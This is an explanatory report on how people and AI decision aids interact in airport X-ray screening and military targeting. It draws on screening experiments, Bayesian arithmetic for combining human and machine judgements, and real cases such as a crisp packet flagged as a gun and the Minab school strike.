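Huegli and colleagues conclude that officers missed the unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the absence of a box. That may be part of the reason, but the experiment can't separate this reliance from the difficulty of the images. The officers without an aid found fewer bombs than the 54 per cent in the table, so they missed more than 46 per cent with no aid to rely on. The experiment also had no group that searched packed bags without an aid, and each officer saw only four unmarked bombs.

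Huegli and colleagues argue that officers ignored more true alarms in packed bags because they found it harder to recognise that the alarms were right. But a rough calculation from the averages for marked images suggests that officers in both groups could tell true alarms from false ones about equally well (d′ was about 1.3), and that those who saw packed bags were simply more reluctant to act (the criterion was about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for trays). Better training in reading images might not reduce that reluctance, but an instruction to search every marked bag would bypass it.

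### A knife outside the box

An officer who correctly clears a false alarm may still miss a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 officers and included 99 in the analysis. The aid was again meant to find explosives. It marked 48 of 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75 per cent, and put a box on something harmless in 32 other images, a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent.

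The first group of officers saw all 32 false boxes in harmless bags. The second saw them all in bags with a gun or knife outside the box, and the third saw half in each kind of bag. The miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher in the second and third groups than in the first. The boxes had less effect on the detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape.

The misplaced boxes drew attention away from the knife beside them, but they may also have been a clue that a weapon was there. Half of the second group's knife images had a box in the wrong place, compared with only a quarter of the third group's, yet the third group found no more knives than the second. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the second group learned that a false box meant a weapon was nearby, while the third group couldn't use that rule because some of its false boxes were in harmless bags. The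 third group's task was more realistic, because real aids produce both kinds of false box.

It isn't clear that the boxes made people stop searching early, since the three groups spent about the same time on each image and the researchers didn't record eye movements. They expect the effect to be larger in real screening, where knives are rarer than in the experiment.

The same officers found 90 to 93 per cent of the bombs, which were complete and not hidden in electronics. Even if they followed every true alarm, they must have found at least 60 per cent of the bombs that the aid missed. In the laptop experiment, officers using an aid with the same hit rate found only 18 to 40 per cent of the bombs it missed. A missing box therefore seems to do much less harm when officers know what to look for and can see it.

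CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) advises airports to tell officers to inspect the whole image after an alarm. This is sensible but may not be enough. The researchers had already told officers in this experiment that a false alarm could appear when a gun or knife was elsewhere in the bag, and the officers still missed more knives when that happened.

Explaining why an aid fails doesn't necessarily help people use it. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 120 students worked with software that put a red frame around an object and the word "Target" above the image. Half of the students learned beforehand that the software could mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two looked alike. They took longer to decide, but their detection didn't improve.

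### Letting the machine decide

Hättenschwiler and colleagues compared letting the machine decide which marked bags to search with having officers resolve its alarms on screen and with giving officers no aid. Officers and machine together detected explosives best when the machine decided. This approach also sent slightly more harmless bags for a search, but the researchers judged the increase acceptable.

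The laptop experiment suggests how large the difference could be. Suppose a colleague had searched every bag with an alarm and found every marked bomb, and the officers had judged the unmarked images as they did in the test. For packed bags, detection would have risen from 39 to about 80 per cent and needless searches from about 4 to 13 per 100 harmless bags. For the trays, detection would have risen from 54 to 85 per cent and needless searches from about 9 to 18 per 100.

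Complete bombs leave less room for improvement. The officers in the 2025 experiment found at least 90 per cent of them with the aid, so an automated decision could have added no more than ten percentage points. It would help most with explosives that officers can't recognise, which they are also most likely to clear.

Whether an airport can carry out the extra searches depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20 per cent of all bags, but feasible to search 5 per cent without extra staff. Officers would still have to inspect every image, because explosives aids miss some bombs and aren't designed to find knives. The colleague searching the bag may find a knife outside the box by opening the bag, but not by swabbing it for traces of explosive.

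The automated decision is safe at an airport because it leads only to a closer look, and a colleague can identify the object within minutes. An agency that labels vehicles in drone video often has no such check, so the airport results don't support acting on the label "military transport" without an analyst's judgement. They might support a rule that staff send every such label to a second analyst or take another picture, if the software gives few enough false alarms for staff to keep up.

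### Approval standards and newer scanners

The European Civil Aviation Conference, a body of national aviation authorities, developed three standards, C1, C2 and C3, for aids that detect explosives in cabin baggage. European rules allow passengers to leave electronics in their bags when the airport uses a C2 aid. According to Huegli and colleagues, the best C2 aids that use two viewpoints mark 75 to 90 per cent of explosives and give false alarms for 6 to 20 per cent of bags. The aids in the experiments above mostly fall within these ranges, but they were simulations. In the two most recent studies, experts placed the boxes by hand, so the errors may not have appeared where real software would make them.

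C3 is the most automated standard and requires computed tomography (CT), according to *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, an undated page from the manufacturer Smiths Detection. A CT scanner takes hundreds of images as it spins around the bag and combines them into a 3D picture. Passengers can then leave liquids and gels in their bags as well as electronics.

In December 2025, CASRA recommended CT aids because they give fewer false alarms than aids that use two viewpoints. Its researchers have mentioned false-alarm rates below 5 per cent since 2020, but the figures originally came from airports and manufacturers, not a published test. Even at a rate of 5 per cent, if 1,000 bags held 15 explosives and the aid detected 80 per cent of them, about four in five alarms would be false.

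Officers can also rotate the 3D picture and look at one slice at a time, which can help them judge a bag for themselves. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) describes an experiment with hold baggage in which screeners found more bombs in 3D images than in 2D ones of the same quality. The gain was especially valuable in cluttered bags, and false alarms didn't change significantly. A conference paper, *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018), suggests that a fixed procedure for resolving alarms on the screen could further raise detection with 3D images.

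Aids for guns and knives are at an earlier stage. Chavaillaz and colleagues reported in 2019 that airports were testing them, and Smiths Detection says their certification is under way. In early 2025, Huegli and colleagues still wrote that they would improve screening if they achieved high hit rates and few false alarms. The experiment with 30 officers is weak evidence of how professionals will use them. Its simulated aid never cleared a bag that contained a weapon, so the experiment can't show whether officers would notice a knife after a real aid had reported "no target".

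When manufacturers or regulators publish results for these aids, airports need the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Huegli and colleagues described the explosives aid in their laptop experiment as 90 per cent reliable, which matches the share of images it got right. An aid that never raised an alarm would have been right for 96 per cent of the same images, because only 16 of the 384 contained a bomb.

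## What does a disagreement between the AI and the screener tell us?

The researchers who tested baggage officers knew which bags held a bomb, so they could always tell whether the officer or the software was right. An officer who clears a flagged bag at a working checkpoint may never find out, and the same is true of an analyst who changes a label from "military transport" to "school bus". What they can infer from the disagreement depends on how often the person and the software are each wrong, and on whether they tend to be wrong about the same images.

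### 6,397 disagreements at an airport

*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared officers and software on 33,819 X-ray images from airport checkpoints. More than 100 officers had, between them, already cleared or rejected the bags. The researchers then ran their own detection model on the same images, and a screening expert judged which decisions were right. The model's output couldn't have influenced the officers, so the study compares two separate judgements and doesn't show how people respond to labels.

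The officers and the model disagreed on 6,397 images, or 19 per cent. According to the expert, the officer was right on 4,812 of these and the model on 1,585. The officer was right more often, but whether the officer should prevail also depends on which of them wanted to reject the bag.

| Officer | Model | Images | Contained contraband, according to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Reject | 7,927 | 7,448 (94%) |
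| Reject | Clear | 1,084 | 339 (31%) |
| Clear | Reject | 5,313 | 840 (16%) |
| Clear | Clear | 19,495 | 0 |

When only the model or only the officer rejected a bag, the bag was usually harmless. The officers were right in more of these disagreements, mainly because the model rejected so many harmless bags. But of the 1,179 disputed bags that contained contraband, the model caught 840 and the officers 339, so an airport that worries mostly about missed items would have reason to side with the model.

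The officers and the model were also sometimes wrong when they agreed. Of the 7,927 bags that both rejected, 479 were harmless. That is twice the roughly 240 we would expect if their false alarms were unrelated, so some harmless bags evidently look suspicious to both.

The 94 per cent also depends on how common contraband was. About a quarter of these images contained some, and power banks made up most of what the officers rejected. If only 2 per cent of bags had contained contraband, and the AI and the officers had made errors at the same rates as they did here, they would have been right slightly less than half the time when both rejected a bag.

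### Contraband that both may have missed

The last row of the table is the least certain. Huang and colleagues list no images in which the officer and the model both missed something, and they count all 19,495 joint clearances as correct. The paper doesn't make clear whether the expert found nothing in any of them or nobody checked them separately.

The true number of items that both the officers and the model missed is unlikely to be zero. The officers had cleared about 10 per cent of the contraband that the model caught. If they also cleared 10 per cent of what the model missed, about 38 items got past both. The real number could be higher, because a cluttered bag is hard for both and the model was weak on knives, tools and other rare items. The expert also worked from the X-ray images, and the paper doesn't report that anyone opened the bags, so the officers, the model and the expert could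 all have missed an item that looks harmless on an X-ray.

One of the paper's main results is that rejecting every bag that either the officer or the model had rejected would find 100 per cent of the contraband. No other result was possible, because the table counts a bag as containing contraband only if at least one of them had rejected it. An agency that reviews only disagreements would also overlook contraband that both had missed, and could find it only by checking some of the images that both had cleared.

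### What it means when the screener agrees

An invented example shows why a second judgement can help. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military transports. The software applies the label "military transport" to 90 per cent of the transports and 4 per cent of the other 980 vehicles. That gives 18 correct labels and about 39 wrong ones, so only about 31 per cent of the labels are correct.

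Now a screener who hasn't seen the labels looks at the same vehicles. This screener recognises 80 per cent of transports and correctly identifies 95 per cent of civilian vehicles as civilian. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a vehicle is a transport after both judgements. In terms of odds, it is a multiplication:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (how often a transport gets this answer ÷ how often a civilian vehicle gets it)

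The odds start at 20 to 980. The software's label multiplies them by 0.90/0.04, or 22.5, and the screener's agreement multiplies them by 0.80/0.05, or 16. The odds are then about 7.3 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. If the screener says "school bus" instead, the second factor is 0.20/0.95 and the probability is 9 per cent.

The second multiplication is valid only if the screener's errors are independent of the software's. If the screener sees the label and it sways them into accepting 90 per cent of the correct labels and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, the factor for agreement is only 0.90/0.40, or 2.25.

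| Response to a "military transport" label | Real transports | Civilian vehicles | Chance of a transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 18.0 | 39.2 | 31% |
| Independent screener agrees | 14.4 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Independent screener says "school bus" | 3.6 | 37.2 | 9% |
| Swayed screener agrees | 16.2 | 15.7 | 51% |
| Swayed screener says "school bus" | 1.8 | 23.5 | 7% |

A screener's agreement with the AI is evidence that the label is correct only to the extent that the screener could have disagreed. If the screener judges the image independently, agreement raises the probability that the label is correct from 31 per cent to 88. If the label influences the screener, agreement raises it only to 51, and if the screener accepts every label, it stays at 31, however many times they confirm it. A supervisor who sees only "AI: military transport, analyst: military transport" can't tell which of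 these happened.

When the AI's label sways the screener, it reduces the value of disagreement much less than the value of agreement. A swayed screener who still says "school bus" has resisted the label, and the chance that the vehicle is a transport is 7 per cent, even lower than with an independent screener. But the swayed screener objects to only 24 of the wrong labels, while an independent screener objects to 37.

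The assumption that the screener accepts 40 per cent of wrong labels is deliberately strong. In the aircraft experiments by Kahn and colleagues, wrong advice caused about 18 extra errors per 100 among the public and 8 among the cadets. Suppose we add these to the 5 per cent of wrong labels that an independent screener accepts, and still assume that the screener accepts 90 per cent of correct labels. A label that the AI and the screener agree on would then be right about 64 per cent of the time with the public's effect and 76 per cent with the cadets'. Even the cadets' smaller effect would double the chance that an agreed label is wrong, from 12 per cent with an independent screener to 24 per cent.

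### Two judgements of the same picture

Hiding the AI's label doesn't make the screener's judgement fully independent of the AI's, because the same blur in an image can mislead both. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely human and AI judgements of the same images are related. In the study, 145 people and five neural networks sorted 1,200 photographs, shown at four levels of distortion, into 16 classes, such as truck, car and bear.

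The researchers estimated how closely two judges' confidence rose and fell together after allowing for the true class, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the least distorted images, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks.

A second opinion from software can be more useful than one from a colleague, even if the software is somewhat less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found several such cases, but the advantage disappeared when either the person or the software was much more accurate than the other. The weakest network they tested did not always help a person more than a second person did. They conclude that AI advice should be accurate and as independent as possible of the judgement it supports.

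People may not allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own when they weigh its advice. Suppose the analyst notices the school bus's heavy wheels and begins to suspect an army vehicle. The label then seems to confirm the suspicion, but the software may have produced it because of the same wheels. If so, the analyst is counting the wheels twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

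*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this mistake would affect decisions. In the model, a person who makes the mistake still benefits from AI advice if the two rely on mostly different information. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, even though the advice contains some information. With high overlap, letting either the person or the AI decide alone is always better. These results follow from assumed behaviour and aren't measurements of real screeners. But Amin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances.

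### Letting a formula combine the labels

An agency can collect the screener's and the software's judgements separately and combine them mathematically, instead of asking the screener to weigh the label. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, do this with a confusion matrix for the person and calibrated probabilities from the software. For each possible class, the formula multiplies the software's probability by how often the person gives their present answer when that class is correct. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 100 per cent.

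Suppose the software gives the bus a 0.62 probability of being a "military transport", and its probabilities are calibrated. The screener says "school bus". An earlier test showed how often this screener says "school bus" for each kind of vehicle.

| True class | Software's probability | Screener says "school bus" | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military transport | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.062 | 18% |
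| School bus | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 80% |
| Truck | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 1% |

The combined answer here agrees with the screener, because the screener rarely mistakes a military transport for a school bus and the software's confidence score was not very high. If the software had given 0.95 to "military transport", 0.04 to "school bus" and 0.01 to "truck", the combined answer would have been "military transport" at 72 per cent.

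Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on small photographs from CIFAR-10. A typical person mislabelled 4.62 per cent of them and one of the networks 6.10 per cent, but the combination mislabelled only 2.85 per cent. Ten images with known answers were enough to set up a combination that beat both. When the researchers used only the network's labels, without its probabilities, the combination did no better than the person alone. A vote between one person and one network can't help, because whichever has more weight decides every disagreement.

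The person's confidence helps too. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Adding these ratings to the fullest model raised accuracy on the most distorted images from 73.8 to 74.8 per cent. The gain is small, but the ratings take little effort to collect.

Kerrigan's formula assumes that, for any given true class, the person's answer is unrelated to the software's. This was nearly true for the clear CIFAR-10 photographs. On distorted images, the link that remained between people's labels and the networks' after accounting for the true class grew with the distortion, and was roughly three times as strong at the highest level as at the lowest. Combining people's labels with a network's also helped less at the highest level, partly because people were by then much less accurate than the network and had little to add. At the lowest level, people were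 wrong 10 per cent of the time, one network 11 per cent, and the combination 6 per cent. At the highest, the error rates were 40, 22 and 20 per cent.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proved that the formula counts evidence twice when both parties use the same features of a picture. In the paper's tests with the distorted photographs, the best-calibrated version of the network never produced the best combination. The researchers also tested images of skin lesions with a simulated expert who saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. With this separate information, better calibration did improve the combinations. The model in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) learns the correlation between person and machine from data instead of assuming there is none.

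A drone analyst may likewise know something the software doesn't, such as the time of the school run, and a formula can make good use of that knowledge. But the analyst has to answer before seeing the label, because if the label has swayed them, a confusion matrix from a test without labels no longer describes their errors.

### Who should prevail?

Most agencies will probably use a simpler rule than this formula. The officers' and the model's decisions on the images from Huang and colleagues show how four such rules would have performed.

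| Rule | Contraband found (of 8,627) | Harmless bags rejected (of 25,192) |
|---|---|---|
| The officer prevails | 7,787 (90%) | 1,224 (5%) |
| The model prevails | 8,288 (96%) | 4,952 (20%) |
| Reject if either rejects | 8,627 (100%) | 5,697 (23%) |
| Reject only if both reject | 7,448 (86%) | 479 (2%) |

The 100 per cent figure excludes contraband that both the model and the officers missed. The paper reports 96.1 per cent rather than 86 for the rule under which the model's clearances stand and an officer reviews its rejections, because it counts as found 840 bags with contraband that the model rejected but the officers had cleared. Officers would reach 96.1 per cent only if the model's rejections made them notice the contraband in all 840 bags without making them accept any more of its false alarms. The airport experiments with red boxes give little reason to expect that.

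This rule would save the most work, because officers would see only 39 per cent of the images. They would never see the rest, which would include knives and other items that the model recognises poorly.

If software is more accurate than the screener, always following it improves the results. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that this raises the question of why a person is involved at all, legal and ethical reasons aside. Accuracy also counts a missed item and a false alarm as equal errors. The officers at this airport made more correct decisions than the model, but they missed two and a half times as much contraband.

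The choice between rules therefore depends on what each error costs. Treating an object as a target is worthwhile when

chance of a target × cost of a miss > chance of no target × cost of a false alarm

Stopping every bag that the model flags but the officer clears would find 840 more items than following the officer's decision. It would also stop 4,473 more harmless bags, or about five for each extra item. Most people would accept five needless searches to find a bomb, but perhaps not to find a power bank.

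In the drone example, a vehicle that the software labels "military transport" and an independent screener calls a school bus has a 9 per cent chance of being a transport. Treating it as one makes sense only if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easily met if the drone only makes another pass, because a false alarm then wastes just a few minutes. But if the drone attacks, a false alarm could kill a busload of children. An agency may therefore need a much stricter rule for acting than for continuing to look.

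An alternative is to let whoever is more reliable on each image decide. Computer scientists call this learning to defer, because a program learns when to hand the decision to a person. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the program must be able to identify where each party is better, which it can't fully do when the person has information the program lacks. A program with no data on the school run can't predict on which mornings the analyst's local knowledge will matter.

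### A second reader or a second picture

Another option is to send disputed images to someone who hasn't seen the label. Suppose this second reader is as accurate as the first in the drone example and makes independent errors. If the second reader says "military transport", the chance that the disputed vehicle is one rises from 9 to 61 per cent. If they say it is civilian, the chance drops to 2 per cent. If the second reader instead sees the label and is swayed as strongly as in the earlier example, their agreement with it raises the chance only to 18 per cent. The real benefit of a blind second reader is probably smaller than in this example, because two people tend to find the same pictures difficult.

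Breast screening offers some evidence on second readers, because two people commonly examine each set of X-rays. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), either a radiologist or an AI read the images first, and a human second reader made the final decision. On its own, the AI found almost as many cancers as the average radiologist (83.6 per cent against 84.3). But the final decisions caught 90.7 per cent of cancers when a radiologist had gone first and 85.2 per cent when the AI had. The second readers' judgements apparently depended on whether a radiologist or the AI had read the images first, and hiding the first answer should prevent this.

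The person who settles the dispute may also reject a correct alarm. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) examined 93 cases in which the AI had correctly recommended recalling a woman and a pair of readers overruled it. Most of these cancers were found only later, so they may have been hard to see at the time. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and the AI had failed to locate it correctly in 36 of those cases. The readers had some reason to dismiss an alarm that pointed to healthy tissue, even though the woman did have cancer. Similarly, a second reader who sees that the vehicle in the red box is a school bus might cancel the alarm, even though an army lorry is parked behind it.

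New evidence can settle a disagreement that another opinion on the same image can't. A baggage officer can have the bag opened, and an analyst can ask for a picture from another angle or check whether the bus stops at a school. A new picture doesn't have the same blur or hide the same details, so errors in judging it should be less correlated with the earlier ones. Gathering evidence takes time, and the vehicle may be gone by then, so the agency needs a default for unresolved cases. The safer default is to search the bag at a checkpoint and to hold fire when considering a strike.

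### When both labels can be right

All these calculations assume that the vehicle has one true class and that everyone defines the classes the same way. When the software labels a requisitioned bus by its appearance and the analyst labels it by its use, neither has made a factual mistake, and a second reader's label would only show which of the two definitions that reader prefers.

Some of the disagreements at the airport may have been of this kind. Many airports allow liquids in small containers and power banks below a certain capacity. A model can correctly recognise a bottle of lotion and reject the bag, and an officer can then correctly clear it because the bottle is small. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the model's 4,473 false alarms on disputed bags involved a permitted item and how many involved a misread shape. Permitted items would call for a different rule or a way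 to measure the bottle, and misread shapes would call for a better model.

An analyst and the software can disagree about what an image shows or about what a class means. One way to tell which is to ask whether a perfect picture would settle the disagreement. It would settle whether a blurred shape has a row of windows, but not whether a bus full of soldiers counts as a military transport. For that, the agency has to define the class and apply the definition to both the training images and the analysts' answers. Until it does, a confusion matrix will count differences of definition as errors by whichever party didn't supply the reference labels.

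Recording appearance and use separately also helps. The analyst could then enter "school bus" for the vehicle and "carrying soldiers", "carrying children" or "unknown" for its use. With a single field, "military transport" could mean that the analyst saw an army lorry, saw soldiers board a bus, or accepted the AI's label.

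## What went wrong in real cases?

To explain a misidentification, investigators need to know what the software marked, who looked at the image and what each person concluded. Public accounts of real cases rarely include all of this. The closest known parallel to the mislabelled school bus is a case in which software misidentified a crisp packet as a gun. In the deadly strike on a school in Iran, the misidentification apparently came from an old database entry.

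### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

In October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting outside the school after football practice. He had eaten a bag of Doritos and put the crumpled packet in his pocket. Omnilert's software, which searches the school's camera video for guns, raised an alarm. About eight police cars arrived, and officers walked towards Allen with guns, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. *Gun-Toting Police Swarm, Handcuff Young Black Man After AI Mistakes Doritos Bag* (Stanley, 2025) relays this account from Allen's interview with a local television station.

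The school and the company say that people looked at the picture before armed police set out, as Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues someone should have. Omnilert told the BBC that its review team had checked the image and passed it to the school system's safety staff within seconds. The principal, Katie Smith, wrote to families that the safety staff had then confirmed there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. But Smith, who apparently didn't realise the alert had been cancelled, had also reported the matter to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.

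If the principal's account is right, the school system's screeners caught the software's error before the police reached Allen, and the failure was in communication. The safety staff at Kenwood recorded their correction, but the alarm had gone to several people, and the cancellation didn't reach all of them in time to stop the police. The drone analyst who recognises the school bus but leaves the label on the map creates the same danger for a colleague.

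Omnilert's reviewers are harder to judge. They may have believed they saw a gun, or they may have had doubts and passed the image on because someone else would check it. Passing on doubtful images is sensible at this first stage, but it is safe only if someone later applies a stricter standard and can stop the response. The safety staff applied a stricter standard, but the principal and the school's police officer could still start a response.

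Omnilert and the schools superintendent, Myriam Rogers, both said that the system had worked as intended. It did its narrow task of raising an alarm for a person to check, but the arrangement as a whole failed when it sent armed officers to a boy with a crisp packet. Stanley blames some combination of the school, the vendor, the security staff and the police, and says the school's account of how the alert reached the police is confusing.

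The police also had a picture. Allen said that officers showed it to him and that he was just holding a Doritos bag in it. Stanley infers from this that they knew the alert came from an AI and had the image with them. Allen's account doesn't establish whether any officer studied the image before approaching him. An officer who did had probably already heard that it showed a gun. In Howard and colleagues' experiment with faces, a label that supposedly came from other people swayed volunteers about as much as one from a computer.

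### A school on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US air strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March. In October, officials said that it had been nearly complete for several months, but that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until at least after the November elections. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the investigation was continuing. The public therefore knows about the findings only from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and parts of their account may turn out to be wrong.

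The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New Indian Express, which retells Bloomberg's account of the investigation, reports that American databases still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility. But the school was now walled off from the compound and had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings. Satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade.

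One analyst recorded some of these changes in 2019. The note never reached commanders because the analyst had entered it in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. As at Kenwood, someone had interpreted an image correctly, but the people who acted later didn't know.

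### Several reviews of one wrong record

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders also reviewed the target. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Extra reviews add little protection if every reviewer starts from the same database entry and judges whether the rest of the file fits it. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of noticing an error. If those chances are independent, all five will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time, but if the reviewers share a starting point, that figure could be close to 50 per cent. Lawyers and commanders also have other questions to answer and may reasonably assume that the imagery specialists have settled what the building is.

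The pictures may not have helped much. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the analyst noticed the changes, so some of them may have been visible in the images the reviewers used. Sources told Semafor in March that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the classification unless they compared old and new photographs. A barracks could also have a wall or a sports court, so the reviewers could have seen such features and still understood the site as military, which would be a failure at level 2 of situation awareness. They could equally have missed the features altogether. Nobody outside the investigation can tell which happened without knowing which images each person opened and for how long.

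According to The New Indian Express, negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the operation, and staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. US Central Command's team for identifying risks to civilians had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. There is also an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. One former official thought it unthinkable to skip this at the start of a campaign, but the reporting doesn't make clear whether anyone carried it out.

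### What AI contributed at Minab

The available reporting does not show that an image classifier mislabelled the school. According to Semafor, the site was probably already on a list of fixed targets that the military had built up over decades, whereas AI at the time was mostly used to identify unknown or moving targets. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for computer vision to look for changes between satellite pictures, but Semafor's sources didn't know whether anybody had. If nobody did, image-recognition software wasn't used at the one stage where these sources expected it to be useful.

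The military did use AI in the wider operation. It used the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and rank targets, and The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts establishes that Claude suggested the school or that an AI chose it independently. A program that ranks targets can move an old, wrong entry up the list without examining a picture of the building.

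Accounts differ on how much this matters. Semafor's sources blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and analysed the photographs, and its reporter argued that an AI would probably not have made the same error. An internet search might have caught the error, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon's investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

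Both accounts can be true. People entered the classification and failed to update it, but others may have checked it less carefully because they thought the software would check it. Bloomberg found that some military personnel expected Maven to pick out inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If users expected warnings that the software wasn't designed to give, they could have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This is the same omission error as passing over an army lorry because it has no box around it. It would fit the reported over-reliance, but no account so far shows that a reviewer of the Minab site reasoned this way.

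Speed may also have contributed, even if no one trusted the software. A system that assembles targets in minutes lets planners propose far more of them, and each target gets less attention unless the number of reviewers grows too. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it. He also said that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

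Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject it, according to The New Indian Express. This suggests that Palantir thought such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier software was at fault. Some targeting experts have proposed a simpler check, an automatic comparison with public maps that would refer any mismatch to a person.

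### Somalia before and after Maven

When single cases are hard to reconstruct, an alternative is to count many strikes and see whether civilian harm changed when AI arrived. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, attempted this for Somalia, using records from Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm in war. Maven reached Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book. Shabibi compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for the deaths per 100 strikes, which are calculated from those figures.

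| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths came from a higher average toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven to just over one in five, but with only 64 strikes in the first period, that change could easily be due to chance.

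The numbers also depend on which strikes they include. The archived page of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007. That minimum is lower than the new analysis's minimum of 104 for just four years. The archived page covers strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out, so the new analysis may include weaker allegations, or Airwars may have revised its records. Much of the information from before 2019 also came originally from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. A change in how thoroughly the reports were collected could affect a comparison that spans that year.

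Even perfect counts wouldn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions (The Intercept, 2019). Before then, commanders had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these other causes.

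The looser rules applied for roughly the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. Comparing only those nine months with the following two years would keep the rules more nearly constant, but leave fewer strikes to analyse. Researchers could also look for a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven arrived later or not at all.

Maven might have contributed to the deaths even if every label was correct, because more strikes can kill more civilians. It was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes, which is consistent with the rise from 64 to 153. Early Maven models often failed in unfamiliar terrain, so wrong labels could also have played a part, although developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. The published counts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

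Shabibi concludes, more cautiously, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, so the burden of proof is on those who claim these benefits. However, the figures don't rule out that civilian deaths would have risen even further without the software.

In reply to questions, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply, as Bot Mutiny relays it, contains no data on the strikes in Somalia. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

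### Strikes that leave no record of the label

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and may not always be able to. In March 2026, a spokesperson claimed that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular air strikes, according to Airwars (2026). Airwars and The Independent had asked about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior American official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. This appears to be the first time the military has accepted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

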